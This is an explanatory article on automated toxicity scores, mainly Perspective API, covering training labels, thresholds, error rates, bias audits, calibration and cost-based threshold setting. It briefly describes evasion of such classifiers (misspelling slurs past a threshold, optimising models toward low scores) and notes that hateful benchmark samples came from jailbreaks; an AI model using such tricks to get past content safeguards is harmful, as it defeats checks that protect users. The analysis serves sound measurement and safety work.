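# How automated toxicity scores are gamed, and how thresholds shape what they measure

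## What a toxicity score is and how it becomes a safety measure

A toxicity score is a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) gives to a piece of text. A higher score means the classifier estimates that readers are more likely to perceive the text as toxic. Websites first used these scores to sort reader comments. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, later used them to clean training text and to check what the finished models write.

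To act on a toxicity score such as 0.83, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. A platform can then remove a comment, a developer can drop a document from a training set, or a company can report that only 2% of its model's answers were toxic. How well that last figure measures safety depends on what the score measures, where the threshold is set, and whether anyone had a reason to push the scores down.

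For nearly ten years, a large part of these scores came from Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw launched it in February 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017). A website or a researcher sends in a text and gets back numbers, such as the toxicity score of 0.9 for the sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, calls it the de facto standard for toxicity measurement.

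### From ratings to a score

Perspective grew out of a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), an early paper from that work, describes how to build such a classifier, in this case to find personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. The researchers drew 37,611 comments at random, but only about 1% were attacks, too few to train on. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. Of these, 17% were attacks.

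Paid crowd workers who had passed a short test then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten people judged each comment, and they disagreed a good deal. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Ten opinions have to become one label, and there are two ways to do it. If seven of ten raters see an attack, the label can be 1 (the majority has spoken) or 0.7 (the share who saw one). Training then adjusts the model to bring its score p close to the label y, usually by minimizing a penalty called cross-entropy:

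L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a comment with y = 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 if the model's score is 0.7 and 0.93 if the score is 0.95. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is smallest when the score p equals y. So a model trained on shares estimates what fraction of raters would object, while a model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most of them would. If eight readers in ten object to a comment, an ideal model trained on shares scores it 0.8, while an ideal model trained on majority votes from panels of ten scores it about 0.97. Moving a threshold from one classifier to another therefore requires knowing which kind of label each was trained on.

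Wulczyn and colleagues got better results by training models on the share of raters who called a comment an attack than on the majority vote, even when predicting the majority's verdict. Their best model ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the same design trained on majority votes. They also found that a model predicted the verdicts of ten raters slightly better than the pooled opinion of three other raters did.

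Jigsaw built Perspective's toxicity model along similar lines. Rieder and Skop (2021) report in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation around it. The options were "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). The workers also marked whether the comment was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening, or an attack on someone's identity. Each of these properties became an attribute with its own model and score.

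Jigsaw has made some of the ratings public in a dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums, about 8% of them toxic. The first record shown in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* is a cheerful remark, rated by four people, that scored 0.0 for toxicity and every other attribute. The training data for the service itself grew from hundreds of thousands of comments at launch to 38 million records by the time of *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). The model described in that paper processes text byte by byte, without a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and emoji. It returns one score for toxicity and can return others for the subtypes.

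How raters understood their task matters as much as how many raters there were. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The raters' instructions were looser, accepting a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, *or* otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires both conditions, while the instructions require only one. A curt remark that would drive nobody away therefore fits the instructions but not the definition. Perspective's identity attack attribute, which researchers most often borrow as a stand-in for hate speech, covers negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity.

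Jigsaw, as quoted by Rieder and Skop, says a toxicity score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive a text as toxic, so a higher score does not mean a worse comment. A mild vulgarity that everyone recognizes as rude can score higher than a coded death threat that half the readers miss. A safety team that ranks outputs by toxicity score and reviews only the top of the list may never see the threat.

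### Four uses of the same number

Toxicity scores were first used for moderation. Discourse, a maker of forum software, offered a plugin that sent posts to Perspective and let administrators set thresholds for warning a writer before posting and for flagging a post to a human moderator. On their early project page, Conversation AI, Jigsaw's researchers advised against using Perspective for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

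Social scientists use the scores to measure discourse. Wulczyn and colleagues ran the classifier they had trained over 63 million Wikipedia comments, far more than anyone could pay people to read. They found that 3.1% of comments by anonymous users in 2015 were attacks, compared with 0.5% of comments by registered users. Registered users still accounted for over half of all attacks because they wrote many more comments.

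The remaining uses are in building and testing language models. Before training, a developer can score every document in the corpus and drop those above the threshold. Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this with Perspective. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice afterwards. A forum user can complain about a removed comment, but when the filter drops a harmless document, the model never learns from it and there is no user to object.

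After training, testers use the score to grade the model. A tester feeds the model a set of prompts, sends each reply to the classifier, and reports the flagged share, the fraction of replies that score above the threshold. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of prompts, and the toxicity test in HELM, a large benchmark suite for language models, both use Perspective scores. garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, also has detectors that call Perspective. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful training data.

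### Thresholds and error rates

All four uses run into the same arithmetic once a threshold is in place. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, and human readers would judge 100 of them toxic. The classifier flags every comment above the threshold, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic by human judgement | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless by human judgement | 18 | 882 | 900 |
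| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the fraction of comments that are toxic by the standard one cares about, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the fraction of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.8. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless comments that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 0.02. Precision is the fraction of flagged comments that are toxic, here 80 of 98, or 82%.

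The flagged share is 98 in 1,000, or 9.8%, very close to the true 10%. This is partly luck, since 38 comments are misclassified, but the 18 false flags nearly offset the 20 toxic comments that were missed. The estimate may be good enough for a researcher measuring how much abuse a forum contains, but not for the 18 people whose harmless comments the forum removed.

Precision also depends on something that has nothing to do with the classifier. Writing b for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

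precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

If the base rate falls to 1%, roughly the level of personal attacks on Wikipedia, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 8 of 10 toxic comments and about 20 of 990 harmless ones. Precision falls from 82% to 29%, so even a false positive rate of 0.02 can be far too high in practice. Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where false flags and missed attacks were equal in number. Their false positive rate was 0.0034, but precision and the true positive rate were both only 0.63. More than a third of the comments they counted as attacks were not attacks according to the majority of raters.

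### Goodhart's law

Once people try to influence the score, its error rates can change, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits in British universities.

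With toxicity scores, the regularity is the link between the score and what human readers would say. A score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which such a link gives way:

- Regressional: choosing by the proxy also chooses the proxy's errors. A developer who always keeps the lowest-scoring of 100 candidate replies will sometimes keep a nasty one that the classifier underrated.
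- Extremal: strong selection leads into territory where the old link no longer holds. A language model tuned until its scores sit near zero may write text unlike any comment the raters ever saw.
- Causal: an intervention changes the proxy and leaves the goal where it was. A forum that masks swear words will see its scores fall while the contempt in the comments stays.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. A troll who knows the threshold misspells a slur until the comment gets through.

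The four kinds often occur together. The regressional kind can arise even when everyone acts honestly and competently, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

How much gaming to expect depends on how strongly a use of the score rewards lowering it. The comments in the Wikipedia study were written between 2004 and 2015, before the classifier existed, so its errors on them can't come from authors trying to get a low score. A commenter who sees a warning before posting has a reason to reword and an easy way to check whether the rewording worked. Training a model to get low scores puts even more pressure on the score, because the training procedure can try far more wordings than any commenter could. The 80% and 2% in the table would describe comments whose authors were not trying to lower their scores, and the rates may differ for authors or models that are.

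### The end of Perspective and what is in use now

Jigsaw will keep Perspective in service until 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for such standalone tools has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration. Discourse, whose plugin depended on Perspective, has advised its users to switch to something else.

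The available replacements differ mainly in who defines harm. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, a web service much like Perspective, which sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Its default model name refers to the current version, so scores can change without notice, as Perspective's did when Jigsaw retrained its models. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check whether a text breaks a content policy, which the user supplies in the prompt. Anyone can download one and keep the same version for years, but whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful, so two teams using the same guard model with different prompts measure different things.

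Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, is also the closest to it. Its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. For comparisons with older work, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. They recommend using these scores only as a fixed historical reference, and using human labels for new work where possible.

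## Checking that the score measures the harm you care about

Anyone using a toxicity score as a safety measure should first write down, in a sentence or two, the harm they want to catch. "Toxic content" is too vague to test. "Replies that demean people because of their religion" is better because two people can apply it to the same 100 replies and see how often they agree. They should then pick the attribute whose definition is closest to that description and compare its scores with human labels on texts from the setting where the classifier will run.

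Social scientists call the thing to be measured, as defined in writing, the construct. A measure has construct validity if it tracks the construct rather than something similar. In their review of research with Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers used its scores in three ways. Some used the toxicity score to measure toxic language, which is what Jigsaw built it for. Others used the identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually acknowledged that the two differ. A third group used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, and never mentioned the mismatch.

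### What the raters counted as toxic

A mismatch exists even for plain toxicity, since Perspective's definition requires two conditions and its instructions to raters only one. Crossing the two conditions gives four kinds of comment:

| | Likely to drive someone away | Unlikely to drive anyone away |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Toxic under both | Toxic under the instructions only |
| Not rude | Toxic under the instructions only | Toxic under neither |

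Problems arise when a comment is rude or drives people away, but not both. Someone who swears with joy at getting a job may sound rude but drives nobody away, while a veiled sexual remark may drive a colleague out of the conversation without containing a rude word. The instructions let raters mark both as toxic, but the model seems to have learned the first kind much better than the second.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 sentences in ten categories, such as blackmail, gaslighting and stereotyping, and rated each by how likely it was to make a reader leave. Their examples of sexual harassment averaged 80% on this human scale and 21.9% on Perspective's. Perspective also rated all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. The three researchers did the human ratings themselves, and kept most of the sentences only after checking that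 Perspective scored them below 0.5. The test therefore gives good evidence of which kinds of harmful text Perspective misses, but none of how often it misses them on an ordinary forum.

The claim that toxic content makes readers leave is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. A platform that worries about losing users should measure whether users leave.

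### Toxicity or identity attack

Perspective has two attributes that could plausibly measure hate speech, and a functional test is an easy way to choose between them. A functional test is a set of short texts with known right answers that checks one ability, such as telling an insult from a quotation of that insult. The best-known collection, HateCheck, has 29 such tests, which its makers developed from interviews with staff of non-governmental organisations. Many of its texts come from templates filled in with one of seven groups. A later version, GPT-HateCheck, covers 24 of the tests with more natural sentences from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

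Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran both attributes on GPT-HateCheck. This is the share of texts that each one classified correctly:

| Group in the text | Toxicity | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Trans people | 77.2% | 89.7% |
| Gay people | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Black people | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| Disabled people | 69.7% | 70.7% |
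| Muslims | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Immigrants | 55.9% | 68.9% |

The identity attack score did better for every group, though by only one point for disabled people. The two scores differed most on harmless profanity (such as a curse about Mondays), abuse of individuals, and slurs that members of a group use for themselves, all of which tend to score high on toxicity and low on identity attack.

Whether the high toxicity score is a mistake depends on which harm the team wrote down. GPT-HateCheck contains a message that curses at a stranger, calls him a loser, and tells him to kill himself. The message is labeled "non-hateful" because it doesn't attack anyone as a member of a protected group. That label is reasonable for a study of hate speech. A company with a chatbot for teenagers would want the message flagged above almost anything else, but would probably miss it if it had picked the identity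 attack attribute because of the table. A team that cares about both harms needs both attributes, with separate thresholds and checks for each.

Identity attack, the better attribute, still misses many hateful texts about some groups. Jin and colleagues found that it caught 97% of the hateful texts about black people but only 55% of those about disabled people and 58% of those about immigrants. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, caught 98%, 93% and 79% respectively.

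### Identity terms

Part of that unevenness comes from the names of the groups. Jin and colleagues filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with the seven groups. Only the group changes within each set of seven sentences, so the scores should be the same. All five models they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, black people or Muslims, and lower scores to the same sentences about women or disabled people. The largest shift, 33.9 percentage points upward for black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, a classifier trained specifically to reduce bias.

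The likely cause is the training text. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of social media posts, 85% of the sentences that contain certain neutral words for minorities are labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can label most of these sentences correctly by treating the word itself as evidence. It then overestimates the toxicity of a harmless sentence like "I am a gay man", as Jigsaw's researchers found Perspective doing in 2018. It also has little evidence to use when a hateful text names no group.

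That figure for HateXplain comes from the broadest test of commercial classifiers so far. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API, which is separate from Perspective. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. They measured error rates on four datasets, swapped identity words to see how the scores changed, and estimated how much each word contributed to a misclassification. Two of them then read a sample of about 2,000 errors.

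The datasets differ in how openly the hate shows. Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, and HateXplain are mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) is full of stereotypes and insinuation. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-generated sentences without slurs, such as one that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The auditors balanced hateful and harmless texts in each. For one explicit and one implicit dataset, the error rates were:

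| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

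Perspective did best on Civil Comments, a dataset from its own vendor, Jigsaw. There it ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one 97% of the time (an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.97), in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports in its documentation. On the other three datasets, its AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.83. On ToxiGen, it flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. A buyer who relied on Jigsaw's figures would not have expected this. Other researchers found a similar weakness with antisemitic posts, where Perspective caught only the crudest material.

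The word swaps confirmed that identity terms raise scores. Replacing the majority term with "gay" in a neutral sentence raised the score by an average of 0.24 across the services, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

In the hand-read sample, neutral sentences that named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false flags, compared with 27% of Microsoft's. Perspective did better on these sentences than its reputation suggests, possibly because Jigsaw had published its early failures with them and run a public competition to fix them. Slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false flags.

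Counter-speech, meaning replies that object to hate and often quote it, made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false flags. Anger seems to be part of the reason, and an angry post against racism is more likely to be removed than a cheerful one. Jin and colleagues found that HateBERT, an academic classifier, cleared 91% of non-hateful texts with a positive emotion but only 32% of those with a negative one. Perspective cleared 95% and 83%, respectively.

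The effect of dialect is harder to judge from these figures. The auditors attributed 5% of Perspective's false flags to dialect, but that share depends on how much dialect the datasets contain. The false positive rate among harmless texts in African-American English is what matters to its speakers, and earlier studies found that both Perspective and academic classifiers flag such texts disproportionately. (A developer who filters training data with such a classifier passes the bias on to the language model.) Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts produced the disparity, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were.

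Some of the errors in the audit come from wrong labels in the datasets. The two coders judged 13% of Perspective's "false" flags to be hateful and 11% of its misses to be harmless. The true error rates are probably a little lower than the table suggests, but the difference is far too small to make the results on implicit hate acceptable.

### Why a new threshold can't fix the wrong construct

A high miss rate can come from a badly placed threshold, which is easy to fix. On ToxiGen, Perspective's accuracy was 61.6%, while its AUC was 0.83. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 would allow about 75% accuracy at the best threshold. So the scores separated hateful from harmless texts better than the 61.6% accuracy suggests.

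In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) ran a classifier over all 1.3 million tweets that members of the US Congress had posted since 2009 and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues list this among the studies that used the toxicity score to measure a different construct without saying so. They also report that when Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores on congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility, F1 was 0.33 at the best possible threshold.

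F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the uncivil tweets that the classifier flags, FP the civil tweets it flags, and FN the uncivil tweets it misses. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The classifier on the forum in the first section, with 80 correct flags, 18 false ones and 20 misses, has an F1 of 160/198, or 0.81. An F1 of 0.33 means that the classifier made about four mistakes (FP plus FN) for every uncivil tweet it caught.

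F1 also falls when the harm is rare, so a low F1 alone doesn't prove that the score measures the wrong construct. With unchanged error rates, the forum classifier's F1 drops from 0.81 to 0.42 if only 1% of comments are toxic. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of items that are harmful. A threshold of zero flags practically everything, so the best F1 across thresholds can't be lower than this. A best F1 of 0.33 therefore implies that at most about 20% of the coded tweets were uncivil. If the true share was close to 20%, Perspective did no better than flagging every tweet. If it was 2%, the scores carried some real information, but too little to classify any single tweet reliably.

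The kinds of tweets that score high are stronger evidence that a classifier measures the wrong construct. Snurb (2024), in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*, reports a talk by the political communication researcher Patrícia Rossini, who compared classifier scores with human-coded tweets. Profanity and insults got the highest scores, while subtler incivility scored lower. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news, and noted that researchers had validated such tools only on online comments.

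A threshold can't fix this because it only splits a ranking in two. Suppose a senator's "damn good news for our farmers" scores 0.6, and another's calm suggestion that a colleague takes orders from a foreign power scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 flags neither tweet, 0.4 flags only the harmless one, and 0.1 flags both. Any threshold low enough to flag the accusation also flags every harmless tweet with a higher score, so with enough pairs like this, precision drops sharply before the true positive rate reaches an acceptable level.

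None of this shows that Congress has become more civil. The 23% may well reflect a real change in how often politicians swear and call each other names. That is a narrower claim than the one in the title of the study by Frimer and colleagues.

### Text that language models write

Jigsaw trained Perspective largely on comments that people wrote in online forums. Chatbot replies are usually longer, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. A reply that turns abusive after that point can therefore get a low toxicity score. A reply's meaning also depends on the prompt. A classifier that receives only the reply gives "Yes, all of them" the same score whether the question was which apples are ripe or which immigrants are criminals.

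*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand, with high agreement (0.846 on Krippendorff's alpha, against 0.45 in the Wikipedia study). The paper reports macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, so its figures aren't comparable with the 0.33 for Congress.

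Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and 0.679 on text that people wrote. Most detectors did better on model-written text than on human text, but a detector's performance on one source is a poor guide to its performance on another. OpenAI's own moderation endpoint fell from 0.905 on GPT-3.5 text to 0.658 on GPT-4 text, while TweetHate, an open detector trained on tweets, barely changed (0.840 and 0.824).

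Much of Perspective's decline came from harmless text. It cleared 81.5% of the harmless GPT-3.5 texts but only 46.3% of the harmless GPT-4 texts. Shen and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often swore for emphasis while praising a group, and found profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective flagged about 390 of the 726 harmless GPT-4 texts in the sample, which is more than the 321 hateful texts GPT-4 produced. Someone who looked only at the flagged share would have badly overestimated how much hate GPT-4 wrote.

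Results for particular groups didn't carry over from human-written to model-written text either. For texts about gay people, Perspective's F1 was 0.804 on human-written texts and 0.667 on model-written ones.

About nine in ten of the hateful samples came from jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the samples may be cruder than what an ordinary user would see. All six models are also old, and their numbers won't apply to current models. The numbers already differed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a team has to repeat the check on its own model's output.

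### A small validation procedure

The check takes a few days of work and a few hundred texts.

1. Write down the harm, with examples on both sides of the line. Include awkward ones, such as friendly swearing, a quoted slur and a polite insult.
2. Draw texts from the product itself, in the right language and at full length, with the preceding message attached. Take them from the whole range of scores. A sample of high-scoring texts can reveal false flags but never misses.
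3. Ask at least three people to label each text without seeing its score. Include people whom the harm would target, because they see things differently. When Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people, LGBTQ+ participants, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.
4. Score the texts with every candidate attribute or guard model. For a guard model, the policy in the prompt is part of the instrument, so keep the exact wording. Compare AUC, the best F1 and both error rates, overall and for each group and dialect.
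5. Run functional tests on the side. Swap the group names in neutral sentences, and add counter-speech and hate without slurs.

Sample size matters most for the harmful texts. If the classifier misses 20% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 percentage points either way with a sample of 200 harmful texts, and about 18 with a sample of 20. Where the harm is rare, the team will have to search for extra examples or write some, and keep these separate from the random sample.

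Some results should stop the project, at least with that classifier. If the labellers still can't agree after a second attempt at the definition, there is no standard to test a score against. If the best F1 is barely above 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of texts that are harmful, using the score is little better than flagging everything. The team should also stop if the texts that prompted the project, such as veiled threats, get some of the lowest scores, even if the average looks good. And if harmless posts by or about one group are flagged several times as often as the rest, raising the shared threshold reduces those false flags only by missing more harm elsewhere. In each case, the team needs a clearer definition or a different instrument, and should then repeat the test on fresh texts.

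## Setting the threshold

Once a team has a score that tracks the harm it defined, it has to choose a threshold. Many people start from 0.7, which Google recommended for Perspective. Whether 0.7 is strict or lenient depends on what the number means, and the researchers who use it disagree about that.

### What a score of 0.7 means

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) interprets a toxicity score as roughly the share of users who would judge a message toxic, so a score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten would. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) treats the score as the probability that a comment is hate speech. Jigsaw described the score on the Perspective API home page as the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic, which fits either interpretation.

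The number of wrongful removals depends on what the score means. Suppose a platform removes 100 comments that each score 0.7. If the score means that seven in ten readers object to each comment, all 100 are toxic by majority vote, and no removal is a mistake by that standard. If it means that each comment has a 70% chance of being toxic, about 30 of the removals would be wrong.

A score works as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the texts it scores 0.7 are toxic. Calibration holds for a particular population of texts, which leads to a third reading, in which the score is the classifier's confidence on a balanced test set. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022) comes close to this reading when it takes values around 0.5 to mean that the model is uncertain. That is sensible if half the texts are toxic,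 because 50% is then the right guess about an unread text. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, the right guess is 2%, and a comment with a true probability of 0.5 would be 25 times as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

Jigsaw never fully explained how it calibrated Perspective. According to Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, it used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. They understood the main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderation across model versions. The early Conversation AI page described the score only as similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, write that the score has no meaning in absolute terms, though they also call it an estimated probability. OpenAI told users not to interpret its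 moderation scores as probabilities, according to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

Vidgen and colleagues compared Perspective scores with human judgement. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, and drew 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of scores, 1,000 in all. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet without seeing its score. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labelled toxic by the majority, so the scores were far too high to be read as probabilities. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899.

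Some of that gap may come from the annotators, who had only Jigsaw's one-sentence definition as guidance. One marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic and another marked 103. Much of the rest probably comes from the base rate.

### Converting a score to a probability

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are toxic. Suppose also that only the base rate changes when a forum starts to use it, so toxic and harmless comments each keep the same spread of scores. Jigsaw didn't publish enough to confirm the first assumption for Perspective, but the arithmetic shows how much the base rate can matter.

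In the test set, which is half toxic and half harmless, 70 of every 100 texts that score 0.7 are toxic and 30 are harmless. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, there are 49 harmless comments for every toxic one. So for every 70 toxic comments that score 0.7, there are 30 × 49 = 1,470 harmless ones that do. The chance that a forum comment scoring 0.7 is toxic is 70 in 1,540, or about 4.5%.

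The general formula is easiest to write in odds. If s is the score, b the base rate and p the probability that the text is toxic, then

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 30.8% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84.5% | 50% |

At a base rate of 2%, a comment has to score 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. Precision at a threshold of 0.98 will be higher than 50%, because it covers every flagged comment, and some of them score above the threshold.

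The UK result, 0.2 at a score of 0.7, matches the column for a base rate of 10%. The real base rate was probably lower, because even the strictest annotator marked only about a tenth of the sample, and half of the sample scored above 0.5, far more than in ordinary traffic. So the formula gets the direction right but isn't reliable for the exact figure.

Measuring the figure takes little work. A team can follow Vidgen and colleagues, who sampled tweets evenly across the range of scores, labelled them, and fitted a rising curve from score to probability. They fitted the curve on 80% of the labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the annotators' decision (lower is better), fell from 0.25 to 0.06. More labels made the curve's estimates more precise, but the gains were slowing by 1,000 labels. Extra labels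 would help most for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed more.

Recalibration doesn't make a classifier better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones, but it can show that a classifier is of little use. The same researchers tested a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues on a second sample of 1,000 tweets, and the probability that a tweet was hateful never exceeded 0.4, even at the highest scores.

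### Weighing misses against false flags

With a probability in hand, the threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Call the cost of flagging a harmless text C_FP and the cost of missing a toxic one C_FN. If a text is toxic with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

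p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the team should flag anything with at least a 20% chance of being toxic. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the team should never act on the Davidson classifier in the UK data, because no score there reached 50%.

The odds formula converts the 20% into a score threshold of about 0.92 at a base rate of 2%. At 10%, the threshold is 0.69, almost exactly the recommended 0.7. A team that uses 0.7 where only 2% of comments are toxic in effect treats a miss as 21 times as bad as a false flag. That may be right for threats against children but would be an odd choice for mild rudeness.

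The harm done by a false flag depends on what happens next. In Talk, comment software for publishers, the default threshold is 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A writer whose comment scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to edit. If the new version still scores above it, the comment goes to a moderator, who publishes or rejects it. When the comment is harmless, the warning takes a few seconds of the writer's time, while the referral takes a moderator's time and delays the comment. A rule that weighs the harm of each kind of error would give the warning a lower threshold than the referral, but Talk uses one number for both.

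Some sites publish comments that score below a threshold without human review, as Rieder and Skop describe. A site that also removes the worst comments automatically needs two thresholds, with moderators reading whatever falls between them. Suppose the moderators are always right and the losses are 1 for a review, 10 for a wrongful removal and 40 for a miss. Review then has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a comment is toxic, is between 2.5% and 90%. With a base rate of 2% and the same assumptions as in the table, those limits correspond to scores of about 0.56 and 0.998. On these figures, almost no comments score high enough to justify automatic removal.

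Many researchers choose the threshold with the best F1 without deciding how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Their choice still implies a relative weight for the two errors. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so flagging one more text adds 1 to the denominator and, if the text is toxic, 2 to the numerator. F1 therefore tends to rise as long as the probability that the text is toxic is greater than half the current F1.

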